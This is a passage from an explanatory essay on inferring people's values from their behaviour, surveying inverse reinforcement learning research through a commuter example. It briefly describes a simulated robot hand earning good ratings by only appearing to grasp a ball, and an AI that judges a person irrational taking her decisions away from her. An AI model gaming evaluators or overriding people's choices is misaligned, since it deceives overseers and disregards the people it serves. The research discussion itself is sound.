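For example, if Ana hates rain and β = 1, she takes the bus with probability 0.86 after a storm forecast. If all her values are reversed, a wet ride is worth +4, a dry one is worth −2, and cycling is worth +1.79 instead of −1.79. With β = −1, she tends to choose the worse option, so she still takes the bus with probability 0.86. Reversing her values and the sign of β reverses every preference, unlike doubling her values and halving β, which is harmless.

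Several pairs fit Ana's behaviour perfectly, and an AI that wanted to help her would act very differently depending on which one it believed:

| How she plans | What she values | How an AI would help |
|---|---|---|
| Usually picks the better option | Dry rides over wet ones | Keep her dry |
| Usually picks the worse option | Wet rides over dry ones | Get her wet |
| Ignores her values | Nothing | Nothing would help or harm her |
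| Perfectly | Doing exactly what she does | Help her repeat every lapse |
| Perfectly badly | Doing anything except what she does | Stop her from doing what she does |

When theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce Ana's behaviour, so it can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. The last three pairs in the table add almost nothing to such a description, so they are among the simplest possible. The program for the second pair is longer than the program for the first by only a couple of minus signs.

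The true pair is probably more complicated than the last three. It has to specify the exact size of each of a person's biases. For example, it has to account for an irrelevant number affecting what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and call it a conjecture. Their other claims also depend on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true pair has the shortest description. They assume a "reasonable" language. Nobody has defined that precisely, but it is hard to see how a minus sign could need a long description in a language that wasn't designed to make it so. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not solve the problem.

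The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* contrasts this result with physics. If two theories will always make the same predictions as general relativity, we can use either. But two accounts of Ana that predict the same behaviour can lead an AI acting on her behalf to do opposite things.

This result applies to every kind of mind, including one that is a Bayesian network. If Ana calculated every probability correctly, her behaviour would still fit both rain-hating and rain-loving values. The methods for inferring values from a decision network avoid the problem only because they also assume that the person tends to choose what is better for her. This assumption is easy to miss because it seems too obvious to mention, so someone who replaces the network with a more flexible model of biased planning may remove it by accident.

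### Assumptions that restore an answer

Armstrong and Mindermann call the missing ingredients normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as good reasoning or a plausible value, and observation alone cannot supply them. People make them all the time. Two friends often agree about what a third wants and where she is being foolish, so they must share assumptions they did not learn just by watching her.

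The weakest candidate assumption is that β is positive. This rules out the possibility that Ana systematically picks the worse option, but it does not show which of her choices are mistakes. A stronger assumption is that her planner belongs to a small family, as when Evans and colleagues allow only for particular kinds of impatience and false belief. The answer then depends on how well that family describes her. Armstrong and Mindermann find a compromise promising, which is to start with a noisily rational planner and let it adapt to systematic mistakes in the data.

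The observer could also learn the planner from tasks where the person's values are already known. If Ana is playing a game for money, her bad moves show how she plans, and the observer can apply this to her commute. This assumes she plans her commute the way she plans her moves in the game, and somebody still has to know what she wants in the game.

Armstrong and Mindermann reject the shortcut of treating human biases as sensible adaptations to the environment in which people evolved. It would require human goals to amount roughly to reproductive success, which they do not.

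Looking inside the mind can also help. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob, who has been playing very confidently, and she has a full house that only four tens would beat. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and think she will win, because four tens are unlikely. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think his confidence means that he has the tens. Her call fits both explanations, but the procedures in her head would differ. If she wanted the money, she would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it was above 0.5, whereas if she wanted to flatter Bob, she would estimate it from his behaviour and call if it was below 0.5.

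An observer who could read Alice's procedure would therefore know what she wanted, provided that the part labelled "chance of winning" represented her chance of winning. But the parts of a brain aren't labelled, so the observer would have to work out what each part of hers refers to. This is the translation problem again, applied to a human.

An assumption that makes Ana look irrational can also give an AI a reason to take decisions away from her. If the AI concludes that she plans badly, it can score better on its estimate of her values by deciding for her. Armstrong and Mindermann note that their framework does not yet have a concept of self-determination that would count against this.

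### Why accurate prediction is not enough

In practice, nobody knows everything that Ana would do, and even a model that predicts her well might not have found her values. Steinhardt explains why in *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification*. Economists often include a variable for utility in a model of consumers' choices, fit the model to sales data and then read off the utilities. This works if the model is right and there is enough data, but if the model is wrong, the variable takes whatever values give the best predictions, and these may not be the consumers' utilities.

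One of Steinhardt's examples is a model of drink purchases that leaves out the temperature. Suppose a customer buys a cold drink on 90% of warm days and 10% of cool ones, and half of all days are warm. She buys a cold drink half the time overall, so the model infers that she has no preference. If the shop also charges more on warm days, the model may infer that she likes high prices. More sales data would not correct either mistake.

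A model with the wrong values can predict better than one with the right values. Suppose Ana finds exercise bikes boring but rides one for 99 evenings to prepare for a race on the hundredth day. A model in which she loves exercise bikes is right on 99 days out of 100. A model that includes her real goal but wrongly predicts that she will skip two evenings is right on only 98. Training that rewards accuracy would select the first model.

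Steinhardt suggests judging models by how well they predict actions in many imagined situations, including ones that have never occurred. This test would expose the model in which Ana loves exercise bikes, because it wrongly predicts that she would carry on pedalling if someone cancelled the race. To pass, a model has to get right every feature of her values that would affect her actions in any of the situations. Steinhardt acknowledges that it is unclear how to train a model this way, since nobody observes what happens in situations that don't occur. One reader objected that predictions about imagined situations also depend on having the right model. Another thought that a sufficiently capable AI would keep trying new kinds of model until one fitted.

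But even a model that passed every such test could be wrong about a person's values. The smoker who wishes to quit might keep smoking even if an effective treatment were available, because he is sure he would relapse. The theory that he values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and does not value it may both predict his smoking correctly in every scenario. Testing him in an unlimited number of random scenarios would then never separate the two theories, because it would only reveal his behaviour in more detail, and Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows all of that behaviour.

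One could reply that he does value smoking and is wrong about himself. This view is reasonable, but it depends on what should count as his values, and nothing he does will settle that. One could instead define his values as what he would choose after careful reflection. Predicting those choices would then be enough. But that definition is another normative assumption, and it brings back the earlier difficulties with predicting what a person would conclude in situations that never occur.

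### What reports of imagined reasoning add

An observer who can't identify Ana's values from her choices could ask her to imagine another morning and describe how she would think about it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, her answer adds no information about her values by itself, because speaking is also behaviour. If Ana loved rain but always chose badly, she would also choose her words badly and say she hated rain.

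Suppose the observer thinks Ana is equally likely to be sensible and hate rain or to be perverse and love it. She says she would have been glad of a dry morning. If the observer assumes that people describe their wishes correctly nine times out of ten, however badly they act on them, the probability that she hates rain rises from 0.5 to 0.9. If her answers may be as perverse as her choices, it stays at 0.5. The observer can learn from what she says only by assuming something about how her reports relate to her values.

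That assumption is at least plausible, and if it holds, people's reports of their reasoning can reveal things that their choices don't. The voting Ana always takes the ordinary bus over the tourist bus, whether or not her parts are unanimous. If she says that she felt torn, one of her parts probably disagreed. Similarly, Alice could say whether she was thinking about her cards or about Bob.

These reports can be unreliable, however. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes what people say about their own values, and that some people revise their view of what is rational after hearing an argument. People also fail to notice some of their own biases. In Ana's case, she may not have kept the actual weather fixed when she imagined the morning she described. Her reports are probably more useful for choosing between explanations the observer already has in mind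 than for measuring her values directly.

### Modelling what an evaluator believes

Developers commonly train AI systems on people's ratings of what the systems do. A rating can mislead if the person is wrong about what happened. In one early experiment, evaluators watching a video of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball sometimes gave it a good rating when the hand was only in front of the ball. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose to model what the evaluator believes the AI did and to treat her rating as a judgement of that. The AI would then learn, correctly, that grasping the ball is good.

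In earlier work, Lang and colleagues represented the evaluator's belief as a probability distribution over all possible histories, from the first moment to the last. Lang and Forré consider this unrealistic, because people do not assign probabilities to whole histories and nobody could write such a distribution down. In one of their examples, a hand moves around a grid of four squares and can press a button. With four possible starting positions and five actions at each step, there are 4 × 5³ = 500 histories of three steps and nearly 400 trillion of twenty steps.

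They replace the distribution with a list of features, such as "contains a security flaw", and a number for how strongly the evaluator believes each one is present. Each feature also has a weight, which says how much she likes or dislikes it. Then

value of what happened = Σ true strength of feature × weight

rating = Σ believed strength of feature × weight

An observer who knows the true and believed strengths can work out the weights from the ratings, then use the weights to calculate the true values.

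Suppose an evaluator rates computer code. She believes that a piece of code is valid and has no other relevant features, and she rates it 2, so validity has a weight of 2. The code also contains a security flaw that she missed. If she never notices a flaw, her ratings are compatible with any weight for flaws. The observer might even pick a positive weight, and the AI would learn to write insecure code. But if she notices a flaw in another valid piece of code and rates it −3, flaws must have a weight of −5. The observer can then work out that the first piece is worth 2 − 5 = −3, even if she never discovers her mistake.

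Lang and Forré prove exactly when her ratings determine the value of every possible history. Some changes to the weights would leave all her ratings the same. If such a change would alter a possible history's value, the ratings cannot determine that value, and the remaining uncertainty consists of all the differences in value that such changes could make. The uncertainty disappears if the true features of every possible history can be built by adding, subtracting and rescaling the features she believes she sees. Roughly, she must notice each kind of thing that matters sometimes, but not necessarily every time.

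Prior knowledge about the weights can make up for missing information. In the grid example, the evaluator watches from below and can't tell some mirror-image positions apart. The observer can't learn from her ratings whether she values these positions differently, but the ratings are enough if the observer already knows that she doesn't care which way round the scene is.

Nobody knows an evaluator's real features, so Lang and Forré also prove that a substitute model can work if it can reproduce every combination of true values and ratings that the correct model allows, and if the ratings leave no uncertainty about the values within the substitute. Any weights that fit the ratings then give the right values. They suggest using the internal activity of a large AI model, which may contain human concepts in a form that simple arithmetic can extract. To imitate the evaluator's blind spots, they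 would instruct the AI to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier and less capable version of it. They describe this as speculative, have not tested it, and have no theory yet for substitutes that are only approximately right.

The proofs do not require the evaluator's beliefs to fit a Bayesian network or any other coherent set of probabilities. She might believe in a combination of features that no history, or mixture of histories, could have, and the observer could still recover her values. Lang and Forré deliberately leave out the condition that would exclude such beliefs, because real evaluators may not be rational enough to meet it.

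The guarantee depends much more on her values. Each feature must have one fixed weight, and the weights must simply add up. The voting Ana has no such weights, since no ratings of the bike, the bus and the taxi could match her circular choices. The proofs also assume that a rating equals the value of what the evaluator believes happened. The method needs this normative assumption to avoid Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because an evaluator with the opposite values who gave high ratings to what she disliked would produce the same data.

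## What evidence would show a breakdown

Suppose Ana takes the bus whenever her neighbour does and cycles whenever he cycles, because she likes his company. She doesn't mind rain, and her choices aren't evidence of how she feels about it. The observer's network has no node for the neighbour. After she takes the bus on three mornings with a storm forecast, the earlier bus-trip calculation raises the probability that she hates rain from 0.50 to 0.99.

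The mistake would show up on mornings with a clear forecast, because Ana would take the bus on only about 19% of them if she hated rain. If the neighbour takes the bus on 80% of mornings whatever the forecast, so does Ana. If she hated rain, the probability of her taking the bus on three clear-forecast mornings out of three would be only 0.7%.

The observer can't detect this with Bayes' rule alone, because the rule only compares the descriptions on the observer's list, and here both fit poorly. The three trips are even less likely if Ana tolerates rain (0.2%) than if she hates it, so they raise the probability that she hates it to 0.996. The observer has to check separately whether the more probable description predicts what Ana does.

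A longer list of descriptions can hide the problem. A hypothetical Ana who dreads rain, and values a wet ride at −40, would take the bus on 89% of clear-forecast mornings, which is not far from 80%. That description fails only when the real Ana copies her neighbour and cycles after a storm forecast, which someone who dreaded rain that much would almost never do.

Alternatively, the neighbour may hate rain and choose by the logistic rule. He then takes the bus on 86% of mornings with a storm forecast and 19% of mornings with a clear one, and so does Ana. Her record exactly matches that of a person who hates rain, so the observer can discover the mistake only by seeing what she does when the neighbour is away.

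### How much a small error can cost

Every human model is somewhat wrong, so it matters whether a small error in the model leads to a small error in the inferred values. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one discouraging result and one encouraging one. They measure the error in the model by its divergence from the person's real choice probabilities:

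divergence = Σ P(option | real person) × log [P(option | real person) / P(option | model)]

This is 0 when the model is exactly right.

The discouraging result is about choices on a continuous scale. For any set of observed choices and any divergence above zero, there is a possible person within that divergence of the model whose values the observer would infer with more than half the largest possible squared error. The observed choices are the ones this person was most likely to make, so the error isn't due to bad luck.

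In an illustration from Hong and colleagues, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the observer wants to know whether she prefers high or low numbers. She picks 0.9, and the observer concludes that she likes high numbers. But people who like low numbers might pick numbers very close to 0.9 a billion times as often as the observer's model predicts. If that range is narrow enough, this quirk hardly ever affects what anyone picks, so the model is almost perfect. Yet a pick inside the range is strong evidence that the person likes low numbers. Hong and colleagues think such cases are unlikely in practice, because the person's quirks would have to affect exactly the choices that the observer sees.

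The encouraging result is a bound that is linear in the model's error:

average squared error in values ≤ (2 / c) × average divergence

It assumes that exactly one set of values fits the data best under the correct model, and that the choice probabilities are strongly log-concave. This second assumption means that, as the values vary, the logarithm of each option's probability curves downwards everywhere, with a curvature of at least c. Roughly, if an option becomes less attractive as some value rises, it must not become more attractive as that value rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks this assumption.

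The bound can be weak even where it holds. Suppose the observer sees the Ana who hates rain but treats a storm forecast as 80% reliable, and sees her only after storm forecasts. She takes the bus on 94% of those mornings instead of 86%. An observer who thinks she puts the chance of a storm at 0.63 will infer that a wet ride is worth −5.6 to her, when it is worth −4. The divergence is 0.038. If the observer considers values from −6 to +2, c is about 0.008, and the bound allows a typical error of about 3.1, compared with the actual 1.6. If the observer considers values down to −10, c falls to 0.0003 and the bound allows an error of 15, which is larger than the whole range. The bound weakens because an Ana with an extreme dislike of wet rides nearly always takes the bus, so her choices barely change with the exact strength of that dislike.

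Hong and colleagues also ran experiments with simulated people. In three grid mazes, each person chose between a distant goal of unknown value and a nearer stopping place worth 1, with lava along the way. Some underestimated the risk of slipping, and others cared too little about later rewards. In a game called Lunar Lander, the observer had to infer where a simulated pilot wanted to land, and some pilots misjudged their engines or were still learning to fly. In all these tests, when the divergence was small, so was the error in the inferred value.

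To test the method on real people, the researchers recorded ten players of Lunar Lander and trained a neural network to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. As the assumed model moved from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation, the inferred landing place became more accurate. This is encouraging, but the test was easy because it pooled ten people into one artificial pilot and inferred a single number. Each change to the assumed model also brought it closer to the imitation, whereas a researcher who adds the wrong bias may make a model less like the person it describes.

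### Which errors a model can tolerate

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out exactly which errors in the assumed model are harmless when the observer has unlimited data and finds values that fit the data perfectly under that model. The observer might want these values to identify the person's best course of action, or to rank every possible course of action as she would. The full ranking matters when the best option is unavailable.

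| Assumed model | When the best course of action is still right | When the whole ranking is still right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | Never, if the model is wrong at all | Never, if the model is wrong at all |
| Logistic rule | In every situation, she gives each option some chance and chooses the best ones most often | The only error is in β |
| Maximum causal entropy, in which she also values being unpredictable | No simple condition | The only error is in how much she values unpredictability |

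Suppose Ana's lapses all come from flat tyres and oversleeping, and she picks the worse option on 20% of mornings however much is at stake. The logistic rule does not describe her choices correctly, but an observer who uses it will still learn that she prefers the bus after a storm forecast and the bike after a clear one. The observer may misjudge how strongly she prefers them, and so whether she would pay for a taxi. The Ana who follows her neighbour fails even the weaker condition, because she usually takes the bus on clear mornings, when she would be better off cycling if company did not matter.

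These conditions also require the observer to know what the person thinks her actions lead to and how she discounts the future. Skalse and Abate prove that an error in either, however small, leaves no guarantee. Suppose the observer sees Ana only after storm forecasts and infers that cycling is worth −1.79 to her. This fits a wet ride worth −4 and a dry one worth +2, but it fits equally well a wet ride worth −1,000 and a dry one worth about +1,709. The two sets of tastes give cycling the same value only if she puts the chance of a storm at exactly 24/38, or about 0.6316. If she puts it at 0.63, the extreme tastes make cycling worth +2.5, and she should cycle.

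Something similar happens with discounting. Suppose a person gets a bonus of 900 for entering a café and loses 1,000 when she leaves at the next step. If each step counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the two cancel and don't affect what she does. At 0.91, they add up to a loss of 10, and she should stay out.

In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate studied how far off the inferred values could be. They use a distance that is 0 when two sets of values rank all courses of action identically and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. They object to the squared error that Hong and colleagues use, because doubling all of someone's values changes the squared error a lot without changing any preference. If there is even an arbitrarily small mistake about discounting or about what actions lead to, there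 is no guarantee that the distance is below 0.5, which they consider very large.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if behaviour changes smoothly with values, a small disturbance in behaviour can lead to almost the largest possible error. If Ana very slightly likes rain, she behaves almost exactly as she would if she very slightly disliked it, so a tiny disturbance can make the observer mistake one preference for the other. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their proof only shows trouble for people who are close to indifferent about everything, and that such people are probably rare. They have not extended the analysis to hyperbolic discounting, risk aversion or limited data.

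These results are compatible with the bound from Hong and colleagues, which limits the average error within a family of values that the observer has chosen well. Skalse and Abate consider the worst case when almost any values are possible. The extreme tastes in the example illustrate the difference. If a wet ride were worth −1,000 and a dry one +1,709, Ana would cycle after every clear forecast. An observer who sees mornings of both kinds, and assumes that rain is equally unpleasant on all of them, can rule those tastes out. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a related 2022 proof that inferred values carry over to new environments if the observer sees the person in environments where actions have sufficiently different effects, even if the observer can't determine the values completely.

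As with Steinhardt's drink purchases, more data of the same kind does not help. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025), the values inferred with a wrong decision model are still well defined but may not be the person's own. A stable answer is therefore not evidence that the model is right.

### Learning the biases from data

An observer could try to learn how a person plans instead of assuming it. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested this on simulated people in mazes where seven squares carried rewards or penalties. Some planned perfectly. Others gave in to temptation, took detours to avoid it, saw only nearby rewards, overestimated the risk of slipping, or underestimated it. Each of the six kinds also had a noisy version.

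An observer who assumes nothing about how a person plans can't separate her biases from her values, so Shah and colleagues tested two assumptions that might make this possible. In one method, a neural network learned to plan like the person from 7,000 examples with known rewards, then inferred the rewards in another 1,000. In the other, the network had no known rewards. It first learned to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted its planning and the inferred rewards together. They scored each method by calculating how much of the possible reward an ideal planner would earn by pursuing the inferred rewards.

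Averaged over twelve kinds of people, the method with known rewards scored 89.5%, and the one that started as a near-perfect planner scored 86.4%. The same network scored 79.7% when it assumed that people chose with logistic noise and 67.0% when it assumed that they chose perfectly, so learning the biases helped. But for people who planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm scored 98.1%, about ten points more than either learned planner. The neural network's planning errors lowered accuracy about as much as its flexibility raised it. The exact planner scored only 8.7% on people who planned well but with logistic noise.

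Shah and colleagues also tested how well each method predicted the person's moves in new mazes with the same rewards but different walls. These are the results for people who planned perfectly:

| Method | Moves predicted correctly | Share of possible reward |
|---|---|---|
| Exact planner | 25.7% | 98.1% |
| Learned planner, trained on known rewards | 62.0% | 86.9% |
| Learned planner that began near perfection | 63.6% | 88.5% |
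| Learned planner with no such starting point | 72.4% | 2.6% |

The method in the last row predicted behaviour best but learned almost nothing about values, while the least accurate method learned the most about them. The accuracy figures are hard to interpret, because many squares have several equally good moves and a method can be marked wrong for predicting one that wasn't chosen. Still, anyone who picked a method by its predictions would have picked the one in the last row. Planning networks have presumably improved since 2019, which should reduce the clumsiness. Better networks would not fix the problem in the last row, where nothing in the data or the method favours the right division between planning and values.

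### Mistaking what the options were

An observer can also be right about how someone chooses but wrong about which options she was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because she hasn't noticed the cheaper pack. An observer who assumes she saw both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging and high prices.

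The simulations used four grid mazes, with 24 random pairs of option lists for each kind of mistake. One list held the routes the person was really choosing from, and the other held the routes the observer thought she had. The loss was the reward given up by acting on conclusions from the wrong list instead of the right one. The median loss was zero for every kind of mistake. If the person's best option was on both lists, the observer tended to be overconfident when the assumed list was too short and underconfident when it was too long, and the losses from these two mistakes cancelled out on average.

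The average loss was much higher when the best option was only on the observer's list and the person had other options that the observer didn't know about. It was 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the observer's list also contained everything the person could choose. The largest loss was 24.7.

For example, suppose two packed buses come past Ana's stop and she takes the slightly less crowded one. The observer doesn't know about the fuller bus and thinks she could have taken either of two half-empty buses that were in fact cancelled. Ana appears to have picked the most crowded bus available, so the observer concludes that she likes crowds.

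If Ana does something that isn't on the list, the observer knows immediately that the list is wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest that a robot should then fall back on some safe behaviour. They also suggest assuming too many options rather than too few, since this makes complete reversals less likely. But this advice can also lead to mistakes, as in the peanuts example, where the observer wrongly included an option that the shopper had never considered.

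### A test on people with known values

With a real person, nobody can look up the right answer. A tester can get around this by simulating people whose values the tester has chosen:

1. Write programs for several kinds of people. Some should reason as the network assumes. Others might follow a neighbour, misread forecasts, plan naively, or stop sampling too soon. Somebody who did not design the method should choose some of them.
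2. Run the network method on their ordinary choices, and record both the inferred values and the method's confidence in them.
3. Change the situation. The tester could send the neighbour on holiday, take away the bike, make the forecast more accurate or fake it.
4. Score four things separately: predictions of ordinary choices, predictions of choices in the new situations, the inferred values, and predictions of what the person would have done on a particular past morning.

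Only a simulation can provide the last of these scores, because it lets the tester rerun a morning with the same random draws and a different forecast. The right answer depends on how the tester programmed the randomness, so it is worth trying more than one version.

The table below applies the test to four simulated Anas. The observer has an unlimited record of ordinary mornings, knows that a dry ride is worth +2, sets β to 1, and fits the value of a wet ride. Chance enters through the earlier measure of how awkward cycling is each morning. For the two Anas who follow a neighbour, this measure affects the neighbour, or is replaced by his fixed habits if he ignores forecasts. The last column gives the probability that, on a morning when she took the bus after a storm forecast, Ana would have cycled if the forecast had been clear. The method's figures are in brackets.

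| Simulated Ana | Value of a wet ride | Bus after storm forecast | Bus after clear forecast | Would have cycled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons as the network assumes | −4 (−4) | 86% (86%) | 19% (19%) | 77% (77%) |
| Takes every forecast as 80% reliable | −4 (−6.3) | 94% (96%) | 31% (23%) | 67% (76%) |
| Follows a neighbour who ignores forecasts | +2 (−5.7) | 80% (94%) | 80% (22%) | 0% (77%) |
| Follows a neighbour who hates rain | +2 (−4) | 86% (86%) | 19% (19%) | 77% (77%) |

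The woman who follows her rain-hating neighbour's lead shows why the scores must be separate. The method correctly predicts all her ordinary choices and the counterfactual, but gets her values completely wrong. An AI system that relied on it might buy her a cycling cape that is worth nothing to her. The mistake becomes visible when the neighbour goes on holiday, because she then cycles on 88% of mornings, while the method predicts that she will cycle on only 14% of those with a storm forecast.

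For the Ana who misreads forecasts, the method is within two percentage points on stormy-looking mornings but considerably overstates the value of avoiding a wet ride. The tester could vary the size of her mistake, from treating a storm forecast as 63% reliable up to 80% and beyond. If the error in her inferred values grows steadily with her mistake, better human models should steadily improve the results, but if the error jumps, a nearly correct model could still be dangerous.

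The value score also depends on how the AI uses the inferred values. Hong and colleagues point out that some environments amplify small differences between the inferred and true values, so the tester should have the AI act in several environments.

Simulations can't show which kind of person Ana is. To investigate that, experimenters could pay volunteers for particular outcomes, so that their values are known, then vary what information they have and whom they can copy. Volunteers should also make some choices twice, because no method can be expected to predict their choices more reliably than they repeat them. Like learning Ana's biases from a game played for money, this assumes that people plan for things they care about in the same way as they plan for money.

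### Signs to look for in real data

| Sign | What it may show | Innocent explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inferred values shift with the context | The model leaves out a cause of her choices | Her values do depend on the context | Change only the suspected cause |
| Equally good models disagree about her values | The data cannot identify her values | The models differ only in ways that never affect a choice | Compare what an AI would do under each model |
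| Her imagined answers contradict her later choices | She imagines her choices in one way and makes them in another | Circumstances changed, or she understood the question differently | Ask what she was imagining, then recreate it |
| Confidence grows along with error | The truth is outside the set of models considered | An unlucky run of mornings | Collect more varied data and see whether the misfit fades |

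The inferred value of an outcome can change greatly with context. Suppose the observer fits separate values for storm-forecast and clear-forecast mornings to the cyclist who follows her forecast-ignoring neighbour. The observer then estimates that a wet ride is worth −3.4 to her after storm forecasts and −33 after clear ones. If her dislike of rain were stable, the two estimates should be the same. But perhaps she leaves her coat at home when the forecast is clear, which would make getting wet much worse. Giving her a coat that stays on the bike would test this explanation, but lending her one to keep at work would not.

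Values can also seem to shift because the person is still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) tries to infer what such a person wants, and notes that earlier work on biased or uncertain people assumed their way of choosing stayed fixed. If Ana has just moved to the city, how she commutes in her first month may reflect what she hasn't yet discovered more than what she likes.

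Disagreement between models is sometimes harmless. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an observer who is right about the choice rule, the discounting and the effects of actions can identify a person's values except for one kind of ambiguity. The values may include a bonus for entering a situation that is effectively cancelled by a penalty for leaving it, like the 900 and 1,000 at the café. Two models that differ only in this way recommend the same actions, at least until the discounting or the effects of actions change.

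Growing confidence in a wrong estimate of a real person's values is the hardest sign to notice, because the observer can't see her true values to check the estimate against them. The nearest visible equivalent is that the method's confidence in its answer rises while its predictions get worse, as happened with Ana's bus trips on clear mornings.

### Failures that no behavioural test can reveal

Some mistakes go undetected only because nobody has run the right test, but no test of behaviour could detect others. For example, a complete record of what Ana would do in every situation can't show whether she loves or hates rain unless the observer assumes something about how she plans. The simulated tests avoid this problem only because the tester wrote down Ana's values in advance.

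The same is true of some counterfactuals about her, such as whether she would have cycled on a particular Thursday if the forecast had been clear. Behavioural tests also can't distinguish an AI that translates what it knows from one that predicts what a person would believe, if nobody can check the cases where the two AIs would answer differently.

Other questions could be tested in principle but not in practice. Nobody can stage a catastrophe to see how Ana would react, or give her ten years to think about a proposal and then repeat the experiment. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much can be inferred from an agent's past behaviour about its model of the world, represented as a structural causal model. Several models usually fit the behaviour, and they can lead to different actions when circumstances change, so the paper works out the set of actions the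 agent might take under any of them. For Ana, this set might include both cycling and taking the bus on a day when she knows someone has faked the forecast. An AI with this set would at least have a reason to ask her, whereas a single fitted network would give it one confident prediction.
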